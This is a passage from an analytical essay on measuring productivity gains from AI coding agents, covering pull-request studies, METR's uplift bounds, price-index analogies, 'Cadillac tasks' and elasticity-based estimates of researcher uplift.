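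A team of 20 engineers with the old mix from the earlier example spends 10,000 of its 40,000 hours a year on debugging. Adding fixes that would have taken a person four years, or 8,000 hours, raises debugging from 25% to 37.5% of the team's work in human-equivalent hours. If those fixes would have taken a person only one year, debugging rises to 29%.

Anthropic doesn't report timing anyone on a sample of the fixes. It explains the estimate by saying that fixing other people's bugs is slow and that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind. Ten hours per fix is plausible for someone new to each piece of code, but the people who wrote it might have needed much less, and anyone would presumably have sped up after the first hundred fixes. Anthropic also chose the case to illustrate its progress, so the case is weak evidence of how common such projects are.

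Logging the engineer's own hours would avoid the estimate, but if supervising Claude took two weeks, the engineer would log only 80 hours, a hundredth of the human-equivalent figure. A suite that used those hours as weights would give the project the same weight as two weeks of ordinary work.

Even an accurate estimate may not settle how many hours a task would take without AI. In a smaller example from Choudhuri and colleagues, a Microsoft developer spent an hour using AI to write a script that made tedious updates on web portals. Doing the updates by hand would have taken 80 hours. Writing the script without AI would have taken perhaps 30, which the developer still considered too much to justify. Either figure could count as the time without AI, but 30 hours seems the better choice, since a sensible engineer would write the script. Similarly, a person facing 800 related errors might first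 build a tool to fix many of them at once, which would make four years an overestimate.

### What agents write and what people write

Pull requests record what people and agents produced, so they avoid some of the problems of asking developers. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. They matched these with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same open-source projects. They read a sample of the merged pull requests, 213 with Claude Code and 221 without, and recorded the purposes of each.

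| Purpose | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Features | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Performance | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version updates | 3.8% | 10.4% |

Features and bug fixes are about equally common in both groups, while refactoring, documentation and tests are more common with Claude Code. One reason is that 39.9% of the agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others. Multi-purpose pull requests often combined tests with a feature, a fix or a refactoring. Some of the extra testing is therefore added work without a ticket of its own, done as part of jobs that developers would have done anyway. This pattern would be expected if an engineer who used to write three tests for a feature now asks for thirty.

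Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and also found that agents added or changed test files more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits. The agents' tests may be worth less on average. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks make tests easier to write, but a test that uses them can pass even when the real components don't work together.

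Results from other datasets depend heavily on how researchers group and label the changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 6,618 by people, without matching them by project or author. Features made up 42.8% of the agents' pull requests and 28.5% of people's, a gap that does not appear in the matched comparison. Documentation (12.0%) and tests (7.2%) were the third and fourth most common categories for agents, while housekeeping and build configuration ranked third and fourth for people.

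Even the 7.2% mostly reflects one product, OpenAI's Codex. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which uses the same collection of agent pull requests, reports that Codex produced 2,029 of the 2,356 labeled as tests. About 9% of Codex's pull requests have that label, compared with 3% for the other four agents combined. Only 6 of the 459 Claude Code pull requests (1.3%) have it, although Watanabe and colleagues found tests in 18.8% of their Claude Code sample. The two samples contain different projects, but labeling probably explains much of the gap, because the larger dataset gives each pull request one label and counts a feature that comes with tests only as a feature.

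Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, show that combining projects can also hide a difference. They analyzed 114,134 pull requests merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java projects. Across all projects, 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the rest. When they compared pull requests of the same size within the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent. In a project where people change tests in 60% of their pull requests, that would mean about 71% of those involving an agent. The overall figures are so close presumably because agents did more of their work in projects where tests change less often.

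Their study also found that pull requests made with agents were more likely to add tests, but less likely to modify or delete them, than pull requests of the same size by people. If that pattern lasts, test suites could grow faster than before, and so could the work of maintaining them.

### A different division of labor or more work

None of these comparisons shows that projects now do more testing than they used to. Suppose a team makes 100 pull requests a quarter, 15 of them for tests. It then gives an agent 40 of the 100, including 12 of the 15 for tests. Tests now make up 30% of the agent's pull requests and 5% of the people's, but the team does as much testing as before. Comparing agents with people therefore shows how they divide the work. To find out whether the mix of work has changed, a researcher would have to count everything a team produces, by purpose, before and after it starts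 using agents.

Watanabe and colleagues provide a partial before-and-after comparison. Some of their comparison pull requests date from before Claude Code was released, but others date from the same weeks as the agents' work, so the 4.5% for tests may be low because developers were already leaving tests to Claude. Demirer and colleagues measured developers' total output before and after adoption but didn't classify it by purpose. Anthropic didn't break down its reported eightfold rise in merged code per engineer by purpose either.

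Usage data have a similar limit. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code transcripts at Anthropic that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Anthropic took samples from each period, so it could measure only changes in these shares. Its staff may have built no more features than before but trusted Claude with more of them.

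Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much larger group, roughly 235,000 Claude Code users, across about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assigned each session to the one activity that best described it.

| Activity | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
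| Writing documents and analyzing data | about 10% | about 20% |

The share of sessions spent fixing code fell to less than a fifth, but the number of these sessions still rose if total sessions grew by more than 74% over the period. The users changed as well, with managers, salespeople and lawyers among the fastest-growing groups outside software. When a lawyer starts using Claude Code to analyze contracts, these percentages change even if no software team works differently. The data cover users in general, not AI developers' staff, and exclude non-interactive use, where agents run without a person in the session. They would therefore leave out much of the added work at a developer that runs agents unattended on tests or experiments.

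The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold, which shows far heavier use of agents at that company. The increase doesn't show what staff used the agents for, and the JetBrains results suggest that token use is a poor guide to output.

### Extra experiments

There is even less evidence on extra experiments. In Anthropic's transcripts from August 2025, 54.6% of the pre-training team's use of Claude Code went to building new features. The company says much of this consisted of running extra experiments, but it doesn't say how many the team ran, how many it ran before, or how much compute the experiments used. One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem, which suggests broader exploration but doesn't show how many experiments were added.

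The other surveys provide only hints, mostly about software. A Microsoft developer told Choudhuri and colleagues about checking three or four approaches before choosing one, instead of going with the first plausible idea. At JetBrains, prototypes and experiments appear in about ten of the 44 descriptions of added work. Agarwal and colleagues asked what kind of value people's tasks with agents had created that week, and 59% of answers included experiments and learning that had not yet produced a tangible result. Trying out a software design is much cheaper than retraining a model with one part removed, so these answers are weak evidence about ablations.

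None of these sources reports the number of ablations per project before and after researchers had agents. The count would need to separate small runs from large ones, because cheap labor should bring back many more experiments on small models than on large ones. The extra experiments at Anthropic would fit that prediction if they were small, but would count against it if many were nearly as large as the company's newest models. AI developers could check this in their training records by comparing how many runs of each size a typical project used before and after researchers had agents.

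## Measuring the gain on the old mix and on the new mix

Even a complete count of added work wouldn't show how much a company had gained from it. If an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken an engineer a month, the company hasn't necessarily saved a month, because nobody might ever have spent a month on that dashboard. In a May 2026 note, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR separates three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done in a given time:

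- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old mix takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new mix.
- Uplift in value is the value of what a person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before, when they are free to change what they work on.

Under some simplifying assumptions, METR shows that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

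### A day of documents and pull requests

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour by hand, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

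The old tasks took eight hours by hand and would take six with AI (four for the documents and two for the pull requests), so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take twelve by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

METR assumes that a day's work is worth √(documents × pull requests). Under this formula, each kind of work makes the other more useful, and a day with no documents or no pull requests is worth nothing. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an increase of 41%.

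In a second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Four hours of work a day used to produce 0.8 of a pull request and now produces four pull requests. The table gives the uplift in both examples and the share of hours saved, 1 − 1/U, where U is the uplift as a ratio.

| Measure | Uplift, pull requests 2× faster | Hours saved | Uplift, pull requests 5× faster | Hours saved |
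|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | +33% | 25% | +67% | 40% |
| Value | +41% | 29% | +124% | 55% |
| New tasks | +50% | 33% | +200% | 67% |

In the second example, a company could correctly report that AI had tripled its engineers' productivity or raised it by two-thirds, depending on which mix of work it used to measure the gain.

### Why the value lies in between

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics. Let t⁰_j and t¹_j be the hours that one unit of task j takes before and after AI. Let x⁰_j and x¹_j be the number of units the engineer does before and after, and let u(x) be the value of a set of tasks x. Then

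U_old = Σ t⁰_j x⁰_j / Σ t¹_j x⁰_j

U_new = Σ t⁰_j x¹_j / Σ t¹_j x¹_j

U_value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

The engineer has T hours in each period and always picks the most valuable set of tasks that fits in that time. Doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value.

The proof relies on what economists call revealed preference. If people chose one option when they could have had another, they presumably valued the one they chose at least as much.

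With AI, the old tasks take T/U_old hours, so in a full day the engineer could do U_old times as much of each, worth U_old × u(x⁰). The engineer chose x¹ instead, so u(x¹) must be at least that much. In the first example, the engineer could have done 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, worth 5.33, but chose a mix worth 5.66.

Without AI, the new tasks would take U_new × T hours, so in a T-hour day the engineer could have done a fraction 1/U_new of them, worth u(x¹)/U_new. The engineer chose x⁰ instead, so u(x⁰) is at least that much, and the uplift in value, u(x¹)/u(x⁰), can't exceed U_new. In the example, eight hours by hand would have produced two-thirds of the new mix, worth 3.77, which is less than the 4 from the mix the engineer chose.

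Where the value falls between the two bounds depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer would do 5⅓ of each with AI, and all three measures would be +33%.

Unlike profit, some kinds of value may have no natural unit. For those, Cunningham and Whitfill compare the hours needed to reach the same level of value with and without AI.

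### The same inequality in the cost of living

Both notes trace the inequality to the Russian economist Konüs, who in 1924 studied how to measure the cost of living. A price index measures how much prices have changed overall. The simplest kind prices a fixed basket of goods at two dates and divides one total by the other. Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, credits the earliest known version to William Fleetwood, who in 1707 compared the cost of living for an Oxford student with the cost in 1460. His basket held five quarters of wheat, four hogsheads of beer and six yards of cloth.

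People don't buy the same things forever, so someone has to decide which period's basket to use. In 1871 Laspeyres proposed the old basket, and in 1874 Paasche proposed the current one. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the old and current periods, their indices are

Laspeyres: Σ p¹q⁰ / Σ p⁰q⁰

Paasche: Σ p¹q¹ / Σ p⁰q¹

For the engineer, the hours each task takes replace prices in both indices. The Laspeyres index is 6/8 = 0.75, because the old tasks now take 75% of the time they used to. The Paasche index is 8/12 = 0.67. Uplift is 1 divided by the Laspeyres index for old tasks and 1 divided by the Paasche index for new tasks.

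Konüs asked instead how much money a household would need at the new prices to live as well as it did before. If beef becomes expensive, a household can buy more chicken, so it needs no more than the old basket now costs and probably less. The Laspeyres index therefore overstates the rise in the cost of living, or understates the fall. The Paasche index errs in the opposite direction because it uses the cost of today's basket at the old prices, when a cheaper basket might have been just as good. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) calls the difference between either index and the true change in the cost of living "substitution bias".

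Historical work weights are like an old basket of goods in a price index. Joseph Lowe, who developed the fixed-basket index in detail in 1823, thought habits changed slowly enough for a basket to last about five years. An AI developer probably can't keep the same weights that long, given how much the activities of Claude Code users shifted within six months, even if some of that shift came from a change in who the users were.

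### From uplift to a ticket-weighted score

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) defines time saved as the share of total unaided time that people no longer spend when they use a tool, which is the same as 1 − 1/U. It is also a weighted average, much like the score for past tickets:

S = Σ(h_i × s_i) / Σh_i

Here h_i is the number of hours item i takes by hand, and s_i is the fraction of those hours that AI saves. The ticket score A uses 1 or 0 in place of s_i.

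In the first example, AI saves none of the time on documents and half the time on pull requests. The old mix is half documents and half pull requests, so S is 25%. The new mix would take twelve hours by hand, eight of them for pull requests, so S is two-thirds of 50%, or 33%. S rises only because the weights change, since AI saves the same fraction of time on each task in both mixes.

A time log wouldn't show this change. The engineer spends four hours on documents and four on pull requests in both periods, so a company that updated its weights from new timesheets would still get 25%. To get 33%, it would have to record the new mix in human-equivalent hours.

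An evaluator can convert a ticket score to an uplift if they know how much human time the completed items still need. In the earlier example, agents completed 56% of past work by hours. If people spend a tenth of the original hours reviewing each completed item, and failed attempts waste no time, AI saves 50% of the hours on the old mix and the uplift on old tasks is about 2. If METR's assumptions hold, the uplift in value is at least 2. The ticket score alone gives no upper limit, which depends on what people choose to do next.

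These figures leave out mistakes that turn up later. *Counting the Bandages* proposes counting the extra defects separately and calculating how much time each would have to take up to cancel out the savings. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

### Cadillac tasks

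When AI makes a task much cheaper, the uplift on new tasks can be far larger than the uplift in value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it cheap, and that is worth far less than it would have cost to do by hand.

Suppose an engineer works 2,000 hours a year and could use ten internal dashboards, each worth two hours of other work. The engineer builds none by hand, because each would take 40 hours, but builds all ten with an agent, which cuts the time to one hour each. The net gain is one hour per dashboard, so ten hours a year, or 0.5%. But the new mix would have taken 2,390 hours by hand (1,990 hours of other work and 400 for the dashboards), so the uplift on new tasks is about 20%.

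If each dashboard would instead have taken 400 hours by hand, the engineer would make the same choices and gain the same ten hours, but the uplift on the new mix would be 5,990/2,000, or about 3. The measured uplift rises with the time the dashboards would have taken by hand, even though nobody was ever going to build them that way, so there is no limit to how much the new-mix figure can overstate the gain.

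Cunningham and Whitfill explain this with a demand curve, which shows how many units of a task a person would do for each number of hours a unit might take. When the hours per unit fall, the gain is the area under the curve between the old and new hours per unit, because each unit is worth doing once it takes fewer hours than it is worth to the person. The old-mix measure replaces that area with a rectangle, the fall in hours per unit multiplied by the number of units the person did before. The new-mix measure instead uses the number they do afterward.

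The engineer built none of the 40-hour dashboards before, so the old-mix rectangle is zero. The new-mix rectangle is 39 hours × 10 dashboards, or 390 hours. Demand is zero until the cost falls to two hours, then jumps to ten dashboards, so the true area covers only the drop from two hours to one. That is 1 hour × 10 dashboards, or 10 hours.

Cunningham gives the example of someone discovering how to turn lead into gold, which cuts the price of gold by 99%. Cunningham spent almost none of his income on gold before, so his old basket costs about the same. He now spends 1% of his income on things made of gold. At the old price, that gold would have cost his entire income, and his other purchases another 99%. Measured by the new basket, he is about twice as rich. But the gold mostly replaced steel and bronze that did the same jobs, so his real gain is far smaller.

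Cunningham doubts that anyone could work out this gain from how buyers respond to small changes in today's gold price, because most of the new uses appear only once gold is very cheap. Something similar happened to one of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors, who started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already made apps easier to build, but not enough for him to bother. Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had greatly increased. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much compared with the effort.

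They suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and that this partly explains why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. There is little data on how common these tasks are. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff would have taken by hand. On these tasks, the staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. One of them also went through eight of their own pull requests and judged that 3.5 would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated human-equivalent hours.

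This figure measures added work in hours, which Anthropic's survey couldn't do, but it comes from one person and eight pull requests. It also doesn't show how many of the pull requests were Cadillac tasks, since added work can be worth nearly the time it would have taken by hand. METR treats the 1.5 to 13 range as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, partly because of such tasks. The language model also tended to estimate longer times than people did for the same work.

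Running several agents at once may add to the problem. The person with the highest figure averaged more than two main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR couldn't tell whether this person was more productive or was using the extra agents for less valuable tasks.

The transcripts also leave out the part of the new mix that people still do without AI. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. This work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 2.5 for the whole day, compared with 4 for the coding alone.

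### Neglected work that was worth doing

The argument about Cadillac tasks assumes that people skipped them for good reason. If a company was wrong to skip them, the added work may be worth far more than it would have cost to have people do it.

Suppose a test suite takes five hours to write by hand and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing an outage that would lose the company 200 hours. On average it saves 20 hours, but the team has a deadline and never writes it. An agent then cuts the writing time to half an hour, so the team gets the suite written. By the new-mix measure, AI saves 4.5 hours. The company actually gains 19.5 hours, more than four times as much. The upper bound fails here because its proof assumes that the old mix was the best one available without AI, and the team would have been better off writing the suite by hand.

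One reason to expect mistakes like this is in the title of an article by Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. According to *The Capability Trap*, their theory of the capability trap started with maintenance and process improvement in manufacturing. In this theory, pressure for quick results leads people to work harder and invest less in maintenance, improvement and learning. The organization's capabilities then decline and its performance falls, which increases the pressure. *The Capability Trap* applies the theory to cases as different as the American health care system and the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

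Software teams also work to deadlines, and people rarely notice the outages that tests prevent. The value of Claude's 800 API fixes, for example, depended on how much the errors had been harming customers. If nobody had measured that harm, the fact that nobody had assigned an engineer to the fixes is weak evidence that they had little value.

Only part of this gain is due to AI. If the team had been writing such test suites all along, a faster way to write them would have saved it 4.5 hours each. The other 15 hours come from correcting the bad decision not to write them, which a better manager could have done without agents. The full 19.5 hours is the right figure for how much better off the company is, but 4.5 hours is the right one for comparing AI with well-managed human work.

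The argument works for tests, monitoring and maintenance, where the benefits are delayed and hard to see. It is less convincing for a dashboard that would save its builder an hour a week, since that person would feel the benefit directly and already had a good reason to build it. A developer could check the argument by counting how many outages in its incident records the new tests would have caught.

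### Shifts inside a category

Dividing work into finer categories doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can also change what they do within a category. METR makes this criticism of Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory.

Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its own chat service and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. On average, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%, a fivefold speedup. They matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. Assuming no speedup on tasks missing from the sample, they concluded that current models could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade.

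They combined the tasks using Hulten's theorem, which estimates the total gain from small changes by multiplying each task's share of costs by the logarithm of its speedup and adding the results. In METR's account, the affected tasks make up about 11% of work by wages, so the total gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or around 17%. Using the logarithm for a speedup as large as fivefold amounts to assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task as it gets faster, and so do more of it. If people did exactly the same tasks as before, the gain would be about 10%.

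METR thinks the result is probably too high, even though using weights from the old mix might seem to make it a lower bound. The fivefold speedup comes from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, whereas the 11% covers everything in the same O*NET categories, including work they didn't bring. One of METR's examples is a request to translate a paragraph into French. Claude may well make that five times as fast, but a translator's old work in the same category could include legal contracts that Claude speeds up much less.

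The same thing could happen with tests. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a week on testing, all of it on integration tests, which check that several components work together. Agents don't speed these up. Once agents are available, the engineer spends nine hours on integration tests and one hour having an agent write simple tests that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Testing still takes ten hours a week, and every transcript in the category shows a twentyfold speedup. Applying that speedup to the old ten hours would suggest that AI saves 95% of them, but it saves none of them because they all went to integration tests.

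Tamkin and McCrory say they assume that the estimated times are reliable averages for all instances of each task. They also acknowledge that people probably use Claude where they expect it to help most, and that the estimates leave out time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic accounted for tasks that Claude failed to complete, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for the chat service and 1.0 for companies that use Claude through their own software. METR points out that the revised estimate still assumes that everything within an O*NET task speeds up equally.

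A suite of past tickets avoids this mistake because its completion rates and weights both come from old work. An evaluator can reintroduce the mistake by updating the weights but keeping the old rates. An agent that completes 90% of the old "tests and tools" tickets may complete a higher or lower share of the new "tests and tools" work that people never thought worth doing by hand.

### When the order can reverse

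The inequality holds for someone who divides their time optimally, knows how much AI helps with each task, and gets value in proportion to output. If any of these conditions fails, the uplift can be lower on new tasks than on old ones.

In METR's first example, AI halves the time for a pull request. If the engineer now does six documents and four pull requests instead of four and eight, the work takes eight hours with AI and would take ten by hand. The uplift is therefore 25% on new tasks and 33% on old tasks. AI saves 20% of the hours on the new mix and 25% on the old.

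A sensible engineer could end up with this mix. There may be only four pull requests a day worth making, perhaps because each one fixes a bug and no bugs remain, so the engineer spends the spare time on documents. In that case, doubling everything wouldn't double the value. Diewert allows for this in his account of price indices. The Laspeyres index is sure to be at least as high as the Paasche index only if people would buy goods in the same proportions whatever their standard of living, and he says the evidence on household spending contradicts that assumption. Staff at an AI developer might spend their spare time choosing research directions or checking results, and agents may help less with those tasks.

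An engineer could also choose six documents and four pull requests because they wrongly believe that AI helps most with documents. METR notes that people allocate their time according to the speedup they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Some people also use agents on tasks where they are still slow, to learn how to work with them, and companies find it hard to give staff the right incentives. How someone divides a day into tasks is also partly a matter of judgment.

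Saving time doesn't always lead to more work getting done. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found in a survey that workers spent some of the saved time on leisure on the job. It attributes this to output targets that stay fixed when work gets faster. The leisure benefits the workers but adds nothing to their employer's output, so a company that multiplied its old output by the uplift on old tasks would overestimate what it produces.

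Diewert defends, as an approximation, the assumption that people choose well. Households may not have consistent preferences, but they generally buy more of what becomes cheaper. Engineers with agents probably do the same, so the usual order is a reasonable starting point when a task has become much cheaper and there is plenty more of it to do.

He also mentions a problem with goods that people can store. If canned beans are on sale, households may buy enough for months, and that week's shopping is a poor guide to what they normally eat. Engineers who have just received capable agents may similarly clear years of postponed fixes and cleanup in one quarter. The new mix for that quarter would contain far more of this work than the next year's, so a company should measure it over a longer period, or again after the backlog is cleared.

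## Estimating the value of a changed work mix

The gain in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks, which can be far apart. Estimating where it lies requires the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, which measures how readily people shift toward work that has become faster. At ε = 0, people need two kinds of work in fixed proportions, for example one document for every pull request. At ε = 1, they keep spending the same share of their time on each kind, so they do five times as much of a task that becomes five times as fast. They move time toward the task that sped up if ε is above 1, and away from it if ε is below 1.

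Cunningham gives a formula for the total gain when AI makes someone β times as fast at tasks that take up a share s of their time. If y is the value of the person's output before AI and y′ the value afterward, then

y′/y = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

The formula assumes that people divide their time optimally in both periods and that ε is the same at every level of cost. The exponent is undefined at ε = 1, but the result approaches β^s as ε approaches 1. At ε = 0, the formula becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/β), which is the uplift on old tasks. As ε becomes very large, the result approaches β because the person eventually does only the faster work.

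### Time shares from before and after AI

Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take 10% of their time. The gain depends on ε and on whether those tasks took 10% of their time before or after they had AI.

| ε | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

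In the first column of gains, the gain rises with ε because the person can do more of the faster tasks. The order reverses in the second column because the same 10% implies a different earlier share of the day for each ε. If ε is 2, the person has moved a lot of time into these tasks, which must have taken only about 2% of the day before. If ε is 0, the tasks must once have taken 36% of the day, and a fivefold speed-up is worth much more on 36% than on 2%.

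Historical weights are shares of work from before AI. An evaluator who knows that agents make a tenth of that work five times as fast, but knows nothing about ε, could defend any gain from 9% to 40% or more. But ε hardly matters for small speed-ups. If AI makes people 1.1 times as fast at half of their work, the gain is about 5% whether ε is 0 or 2.

Cunningham's literature reviews, which take five minutes a day instead of eight hours, are a more extreme case. Five minutes is 1% of an eight-hour day. If ε is 1, the formula gives a gain of 4.9%, and if ε is 2, it gives 1%.

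If the time shares from both periods are available, they reveal ε. Let s₀ be the share before AI and s₁ the share afterward. In Cunningham's model,

s₁/(1 − s₁) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × β^(ε − 1)

Suppose the tasks that became five times as fast went from 10% of someone's time to 20%. The left side of the equation is then 1/4 and the first term on the right is 1/9, so β^(ε − 1) is 2.25. That makes ε about 1.5 and the gain 26%. If the share had stayed at 10%, ε would be 1 and the gain 17.5%. If it had fallen to 5%, ε would be about 0.5 and the gain 12%. A developer could take both shares from timesheets, but a new project or a reorganization can also change how people spend their time, and the estimate would wrongly include that change in the response to AI.

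### Tasks that nobody did before

This method fails for added work that nobody spent time on before. If s₀ is zero, then for any speed-up and any ε, the formula gives a gain of zero and predicts that people will still spend no time on the task. It therefore cannot describe a task that goes from 0% of a person's time to 10%.

Even when both shares and the speed-up are known, the gain could be almost anything between the two limits. Suppose a task that nobody used to do becomes five times as fast, and someone now spends 10% of their time on it. Suppose also that the rest of their work is worth the same amount per hour however much of it they do. If the task is barely worth doing now, the gain is close to zero. If it was almost worth doing before the speed-up, that 10% of their time now produces nearly as much value as 50% used to, and the gain is close to 40%.

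A constant ε describes people who respond in the same proportion to every fall in cost. For a Cadillac task, people don't respond at all until the cost is low enough, and then respond strongly. Cunningham therefore calls the elasticity "not useful" for this problem in his notes. He suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI. He also suggests adding an artificial delay, such as a minute of CAPTCHAs, to see which tasks people give up. If someone gives up a task because of one extra minute, it was worth little more to them than the time it already took.

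### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a model of this kind to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer implies about its researchers' output. Merged code per engineer is the total number of merged lines divided by the number of contributors, so the rise may not describe the median engineer. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024, a period over which Anthropic says the average stayed constant.

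He wants to know how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to match what they now produce with it. He calls this researcher uplift. It leaves out compute, so it isn't the same as the speed-up of AI progress.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and that AI doesn't speed up their other work. With ε = 1 between code and other work, output is the square root of the product of the two. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

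Kwa's estimate that researchers spent half their time coding is the typical answer from people he asked, and he is unsure of it. More generally, uplift is 8^s, where s is the share of time spent coding. The uplift would be 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and about 4.3 if they spent 70%.

The value of ε matters much less. Code output rises by a factor M, which equals the coding speed-up β multiplied by the change in time spent coding. Kwa shows that M = β^ε / U^(ε − 1), where U is the researcher uplift. If M is fixed at 8 and researchers originally spent half their time coding, each value of ε implies a particular speed-up, share of time now spent coding, and uplift.

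| ε | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if agents made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the eightfold rise. For the same rise, a larger speed-up therefore implies that extra code is less useful, so the two offset each other.

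They offset each other this closely only because the rise happens to be about eightfold. For ε near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ s(1 − s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (ε − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2 (M = e², or about 7.4). At M = 8 the term is 0.08, so uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any ε from 0.5 to 2. For the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline, the model gives an uplift of 1.7 at ε = 0.5 and 1.5 at ε = 2. If code output reaches 20 times the baseline, the uplift will be 3.4 at ε = 0.5 and 6.0 at ε = 2. Repeating the calculation a year from now will probably require a good estimate of ε.

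The eightfold rise also helps rule out very low values of ε. At ε = 0, code output could at most double, because even if coding took no time, a researcher could only double the other work that each piece of code requires. Kwa thinks coding has sped up by a factor of less than 23 and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which together imply an ε of at least 0.5. This argument assumes that people divide their time sensibly. If they write more code than is useful, code output can rise eightfold whatever ε is.

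### When agents speed up the less important code more

The 2.8 estimate comes from treating all code alike, but agents probably speed up writing a throwaway script more than changing a training run that costs millions of dollars. Kwa's second model splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. The speed-up for high-stakes coding is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes coding, so if agents make low-stakes coding 27 times as fast, they make high-stakes coding three times as fast. He sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.5, on the grounds that one can't easily replace the other.

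| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes | Speed-up, high-stakes | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4× | 2.1× | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8× | 2.4× | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6× | 2.8× | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9× | 3.6× | 2.66 |

A line count weights every line equally, but much of the eightfold rise consists of low-stakes lines that add less to output. Kwa considers shares of low-stakes code outside 30% to 90% implausible, which leaves an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. The elasticity matters more here than in the first model. At a 30% share, varying the elasticity between 0.5 and 2 can change the uplift by 17%.

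A developer that measured work in lines of code or human-equivalent hours would give the most weight to the work that agents had made cheapest. This is another form of the problem with historical weights. Kwa's model corrects for it only as far as its assumed elasticities are right.

### Longer, less useful and more enjoyable code

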